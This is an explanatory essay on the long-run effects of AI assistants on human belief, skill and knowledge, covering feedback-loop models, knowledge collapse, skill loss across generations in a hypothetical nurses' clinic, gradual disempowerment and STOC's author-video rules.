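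The speed of retraining also matters. Developers don't know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on the AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues look for training weights that would help across a range of possibilities. A range of such weights exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but there are essentially none if it updates too fast, because it keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced.

The two models therefore differ on whether a large group can become extremely overconfident, but both predict problems when an AI learns from people it has influenced. Neither shows how resistant the group would be to new evidence in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that no new evidence arrives after the start, so agreement is built into their model.

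### One provider or several

Real users can choose between ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others, but this competition protects them only if the competitors' data stays separate. If the hundred users with trust of 0.11 divide that trust equally between two AIs that both learn from everyone, (*N* − 1)*ab* is still 1.21 in effect, and nothing improves. If each AI instead has 50 users and learns only from them, the figure is 50 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.605, well below the threshold. This separation is hard to ensure when competitors all collect text from the same web.

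*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two systems that train on each other's outputs as well as their own. With enough real data, they still settle into one stable outcome. A system on its own always gets closer to its users' tastes when it trains on more of what they pick. With two systems, those picks also change the second system, whose outputs then become training data for the first. If the two sets of users want different things, training the first system on more of its users' picks can make it suit them less well. The paper holds users' tastes fixed, so nobody yet has a result that covers both several systems and changing users.

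Acemoglu and colleagues find a stronger case for variety. In an extended version of their model, each group knows about one topic, and a local AI learns about that topic only from the group that knows it. Local systems bring people closer to the truth on every topic than having no AI at all. Replacing them with one global system leaves people further from the truth on at least one topic. They assume that each group relies on the AI for its own topic more than the other group does. A hospital that trained an assistant on its nurses' notes might satisfy this assumption for wound care, but probably not for advice about teenagers.

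### Checking against the world

Users in Qiu and colleagues' model can only revise a shared belief by averaging in another measurement, so they can't test the belief and throw it out when it fails. Qiu and colleagues mention that lock-in could be counteracted by fact-checking and by AI abilities that don't come from people's opinions, but leave open how strong these forces are.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses a model that includes such a test. The model builds on a puzzle from the anthropologist Alan Rogers, who showed in 1988 that easy copying need not make a population better off. As copying spreads, fewer people learn for themselves, and copied knowledge goes out of date when the world changes. In the model, copying from an AI leads to the same result. But the population does benefit if people override the AI and relearn for themselves whenever a copied answer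 fails.

People can do this only when they notice a failure. The nurse will soon find out if her assistant sends her to the wrong street, but she may never find out if it wrongly tells her that her son is just tired.

Checking also takes effort, and AI may reduce the effort people make. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which a doctor who struggles with a difficult case helps the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge. If AI advice is good enough for the patient, the doctor struggles less and adds less to that knowledge, and eventually the AI has worse knowledge to draw on. The paper stresses that knowledge collapses this way only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs. Students in Strömberg and colleagues' study did spend less time on homework after they started using AI, though homework adds nothing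 to public knowledge.

Qiu and colleagues optimistically assume that everyone keeps measuring at the same rate forever, no matter how much they trust the AI. In reality, users can stop measuring, like a nurse who no longer looks up drugs.

### Putting numbers on the assumptions

Researchers could measure users' trust in an AI, *b*, fairly easily. They would ask people for an estimate and how sure they are, show them the AI's answer with its stated confidence, and ask again. If a person and the AI were equally confident and the person moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's answer, then *b* / (1 + *b*) = 0.25, so *b* would be a third. Experiments like Glickman and Sharot's already collect similar data. The value of *b* would surely differ between questions about drug doses and questions about family quarrels.

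The AI's trust in users is harder to measure because it depends on how a company trains the AI. Outsiders could still estimate it for openly available models. To test whether trust falls with group size, they could train two copies of one model, one on opinions from a thousand people and the other on opinions from a hundred thousand with the same split of views, and see whether the second copy was more confident or just as unsure.

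Measuring the drift in tastes requires following the same people for years, as Kirk and colleagues did with their returning participants, and comparing them with people who saw different outputs. Only companies know what share of their training data predates chatbots or comes from people chatbots haven't influenced, and even they may only be able to estimate it roughly.

The signs of falling diversity in WildChat can't substitute for these measurements, because opinions in Qiu and colleagues' model converge on both sides of the threshold. People agree below the threshold because they have found the truth, and above it because they have stopped responding to evidence. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to give people good evidence against something they and their assistant both believe, and see whether the person or the assistant changes their answer.

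## Arguments about later generations

Children born in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, so nobody can yet test them at thirty or test their grandchildren. Even a sixty-year study that began now would be hard to interpret, because companies would replace the AI assistants many times during it and few comparable children might grow up without them.

Writers on later generations reason from subjects they know better. Some look at the surroundings one generation leaves to the next. Economists ask which skills employers and workers will still find worth paying for. Biologists study earlier cases in which two kinds of organism came to depend on each other. Such arguments can show how a loss of ability might build up over generations, but its likelihood depends on quantities nobody has measured.

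### What children inherit

Suppose the nurse's clinic employs 40 nurses who each work for 40 years, so one retires and one joins every year. In 2026 all of them can write a letter to a doctor without help. From then on, new nurses use the assistant from their first day and never learn to write one themselves.

| Year | Nurses who can write a letter unaided | What going back would take |
|---|---|---|
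| 2026 | 40 | A few weeks of slower work |
| 2036 | 30 | Thirty nurses teach ten |
| 2056 | 10 | Ten nurses near retirement teach thirty |
| 2066 | 0 | Everyone learns from old letters or from outsiders |

Meanwhile the clinic changes around them. Managers set the number of visits assuming that letters take no time to write. The doctors' software is designed for letters in the assistant's format. Nursing schools drop the written exam, and later hire lecturers who never sat it. Each change makes sense once the others have happened, and together they form the ecological inheritance of a nurse who starts work in 2066.

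The habit becomes hard to reverse once the clinic stops leaving time for the old way, because a nurse can't go back to it alone. It becomes much harder once too few people are left to teach it, because then even the clinic can't bring the old way back on its own.

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that nurses who once learned to write letters never lose the skill. If they lost it after five years without practice, the clinic would run out of teachers in 2031. It would then need outside help, as the Finnish accountants did when they turned to their old supplier's staff.

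Adults such as these nurses can remember having a skill they have lost, but a child who has always asked an assistant how to make up with a friend may not think of making up as something people learn to do.

### Who teaches beginners

Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully write it down and beginners have to learn it by working beside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens when machines take over some of the beginners' work. In the model, people live for two periods, first as beginners and then as experts, and each beginner ends up as skilled as the expert they worked for.

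In a simple example, one expert has a skill of 10 and another has a skill of 6. At first the better expert needs four beginners and trains the only four available, so the next generation's average skill is 10. Then a machine starts doing half of the beginners' tasks. The better expert now needs only two beginners, and the other two go to the weaker expert, who previously couldn't find staff. Output rises immediately because both experts are now producing, and there are still four junior jobs. But the next generation's average skill falls to 8, and those beginners will later train others.

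Beginners would pay to train under a better expert, since it would raise their earnings for life. But they have no savings, and no bank will lend against skills they don't yet have. They can offer only their work, which AI has made less valuable.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the better expert enough supervision time to run three times as many projects, she will need six beginners instead of four, and her skill will spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the more pessimistic case better, because young workers have done relatively badly in the occupations most exposed to AI. But researchers haven't yet tracked where those young people went or whom they are learning from.

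*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that expertise depends on people "willing to remain slower for a while". When AI does the basic work, companies may stop training beginners just as they come to depend more on experts to choose, review and correct its output.

Both arguments assume that beginners learn little from the AI. But the customer-support agents that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied did learn from an assistant trained on the best agents' conversations. Such an assistant could teach every beginner some of the better experts' skill, at least where that skill shows up in words. It would help less with a skill such as noticing that a patient is hiding pain.

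### Could shared knowledge run out?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that AI could improve people's decisions today and still leave a later society with no usable general knowledge. In its model, mentioned in the previous section, doctors who get good advice from AI put less effort into difficult cases and so add less to medical knowledge.

They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. They assume that knowledge of a particular case is worthless without general knowledge.

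General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and treatments appear. If *K* is the stock of it and *E* is what people add in each period, then:

1 / (new *K*) = 1 / (*K* + *E*) + drift

If the drift is 0.1, a stock of 5 stays at 5 when people add 5 each period, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If they add only 1, the stock falls to 3.75, then to about 3.2, and eventually settles near 2.7. If they add nothing, it shrinks towards zero.

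In the full model, the decline in general knowledge reinforces itself, because people with less of it gain less from studying a case and so study less. But once little knowledge is left, it falls to zero only if people respond very sharply to incentives, so that halving the reward for effort cuts effort to less than a sixteenth of its previous level. If they respond less sharply, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but some of it survives.

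Such a sharp response seems unlikely among doctors, who have to pass exams and can lose their licences. It seems more plausible among programmers who answer strangers' questions for free. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a finding that questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have done the same reasoning in private chats, and may have spent the time they saved on harder problems. Kallel and El Louadi stress that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to better AI, although the result depends on it.

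Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are all alike, live for one period and learn only to make their own decisions. Real societies have older experts who teach because they care about their apprentices or their reputations. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers. In every population anthropologists have studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive. Even a small, steady contribution from these experts would keep the stock above zero, just as adding 1 each period kept it near 2.7.

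Robbins is right about the mathematics, but the people who would be old experts in 2066 are only beginners in 2026. If they never learn the work, the supply of old experts will run out too.

The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge, which is no longer true everywhere. *Explaining the New Policies*, from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, describes AI tools that make it much easier to write papers solving important open problems, even for authors who don't understand them. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some new knowledge, and the stock of general knowledge stops falling before it reaches zero. But the model doesn't distinguish knowledge that people understand from knowledge that exists only in papers and computers.

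The MIT Stone Center derives a two-stage policy from the model: a moratorium on AI that gives personalised recommendations until public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. This would give today's patients worse advice to benefit future ones, based on a number nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi consider it politically infeasible. The model also supports a much easier policy, pooling what people learn more effectively, which wouldn't require making anyone's assistant worse. If the nurse's clinic published what its staff noticed about a new drug, each hour of their effort would add more to *K*.

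### When the economy needs fewer people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels. Companies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. As AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people, that need weakens.

The same reason explains much of the investment in human skills. States paid for mass schooling partly because they needed capable workers and soldiers. If most tax revenue came from AI companies' profits, a government could neglect its schools and lose little income. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

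Skills can decline even before AI is good enough to replace them, through a process called "anticipatory disinvestment". For example, a seventeen-year-old who is good at languages might study something else because she expects AI to take over translation by the time she qualifies. If enough people do the same, translation courses close. Companies then need AI translation because there are too few translators, even if the AI is worse than she expected.

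People who do less of the work also have less influence. A nurses' strike is effective because patients need nurses, but a nurse who only approves an assistant's decisions can't disrupt much by striking. This makes it harder for her to demand the training and time that would restore her skills. And if she has lost the habit of weighing evidence, she will make poorer use of her vote. Voters could ask the state to protect them, but if they no longer earned a living and relied on the state for support, it would no longer depend on their work or taxes.

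*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a reasonable objection to the extreme outcome, in which people have almost no useful work left. It is a weaker objection to the argument about skills, because the teenager would give up translation if she expected AI to keep improving, even if it then stopped improving and her choice proved unnecessary.

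The comparison with oil states is also less clear-cut, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in the 1960s and has kept both its democracy and good schools. This suggests that much depends on a country's institutions when the money arrives. Voters in a democracy can decide to protect education while they still have the power, although they would have to act before the loss was obvious.

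People also practise skills that aren't economically necessary. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still study the game. But chess is fun, and players can see themselves improve. Few people would learn to write referral letters or check tax forms for pleasure.

### Could people and AI become one organism?

AI could change human genes by affecting who has children. In a 2024 paper described by SciTechDaily, the evolutionary biologist Robert Brooks concludes that this effect will probably be small compared with AI's effects on people's lives and culture. He also warns against confident forecasts, because evolution can be hard to predict even for organisms in controlled conditions.

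In an opinion piece, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could come to function as a single unit on which natural selection acts. Bownds (2025) reproduces the opening of the piece in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* One precedent Rainey and Hochberg give is the complex cell, which arose when one microbe came to live inside another. The inner microbe's descendants, mitochondria, have lost most of their genes and can't survive outside the cell.

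People and AI would form a new individual only if the combination reproduced and its offspring resembled it, so dependence alone is not enough. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes three possibilities. First, AI might persist and change without reproducing, as today's language models broadly do when companies retrain them. It would then influence human evolution, but people and AI would not form a new individual. Second, AI systems might copy themselves, evolve and enter partnerships with people. Third, children might inherit AI systems derived from their parents' systems.

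In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) calls some of these transitions "imminently realizable" because passing on an AI system requires only copying its algorithms to a child's device. The nurse's son could receive a copy of her assistant, with its record of how she handles money, patients and quarrels, and later pass it on to his children.

A rule of this kind could start tomorrow, but natural selection among families with different assistants would take centuries, and companies replace their models within months. Unrelated neighbours also use the same few models, so selection would have very little to act on beyond what each family's assistant remembers about them.

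*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, adds that the outcome depends on how societies govern AI, so a merger isn't inevitable even on Rainey and Hochberg's view. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what more such a combination would need to count as a single mind.

The clinic example is more relevant to the loss of skills than the evolutionary proposals are. Within one working life, and without any genetic change, a clinic can run out of people who can write a letter, whereas mitochondria lost the ability to live on their own over an enormous number of generations.

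### What the two sides disagree about

History supports the optimists. *Becoming human in the age of AI* argues that the adaptive capacities that let humans thrive on every continent will also shape how they live with AI. As Laland and Brown point out, people can rebuild surroundings they find harmful. They also usually learn new skills as old ones become less useful. Nurses who never write letters might become much better at talking to frightened patients. If the assistant's letters were reliably better than any nurse's, making all forty nurses keep practising would take time from patients without benefiting them.

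This argument is persuasive for letters that only put a nurse's decisions into words, but less persuasive for the decisions themselves. There, the two sides disagree about whether people must be competent at a task to judge and correct an AI that does it.

Checking work doesn't always require someone who could do it. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and software can confirm a mathematical proof that no person has followed. But if an assistant leaves the one important symptom out of a letter to a doctor, the doctor won't know anything is missing, and the patient may never learn why the treatment failed. A second AI system could check the first, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes. The pessimists' case therefore depends on tasks where errors matter and only practised people notice them. Nobody knows what share of human work is like that, and it may shrink as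 automatic checks improve.

The other disagreement is about speed. Even where human competence is necessary, its loss becomes permanent only if abilities disappear faster than institutions respond. Suppose the clinic takes ten years to notice that its nurses have stopped judging what belongs in a letter, five more to agree on a remedy and another five to train people, finishing in 2046. If the older nurses keep their skill until they retire, half the staff can still teach the others. If they lose it by 2031, the clinic is fifteen years too late. Which case applies depends on how fast unused skills fade and how soon anyone notices, so the argument that institutions have always adapted doesn't settle it.

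### Authors who have to explain their papers

STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. Its organisers were early to worry about a flood of papers by authors who had used AI to solve problems they didn't understand. So for 2027 they limited each author to five submissions, made the papers public under the authors' names and required a video with each one.

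STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen for 20 to 30 minutes and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the authors overcame the difficulties. Authors may use AI for the research and the slides, but a person must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

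A correct and important theorem can therefore fail because its authors can't explain it. The rule makes sense only because STOC is meant to help researchers learn from one another as well as to collect true theorems. That learning doesn't work if speakers can't answer basic questions about their own results.

The video is an imperfect test. An author could rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. Someone might also understand a proof well enough to present it without being able to find one. The rule does more to protect people's ability to follow and judge AI's work than their ability to do it unaided. The ability to follow and judge may be more important for the dispute about later generations.

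Hiring rules could have more influence on what young researchers bother to learn. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a statement by a group of theory faculty that urges departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and to test thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. One suggested method is a "chalk talk" at a blackboard, where the audience can ask questions. Fortnow adds that an AI interviewer could also check understanding, but suspects departments would feel queasy about using one.

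It is too early to tell whether any of this works. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as the year before and slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 its organisers had expected. There might have been many more without the limits. The organisers call the rules experiments and plan to keep the ones that work. They could test whether the videos protect understanding by asking authors unrehearsed questions at the conference and comparing their answers with their performance on video.

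STOC also had an advantage that many institutions lack, because the 99 members of its programme committee work in the field and have a good chance of recognising an author who doesn't understand a proof. A clinic manager who has never written a referral letter can see that the nurses' letters are fluent and arrive on time, but can't tell when one leaves out an important symptom.
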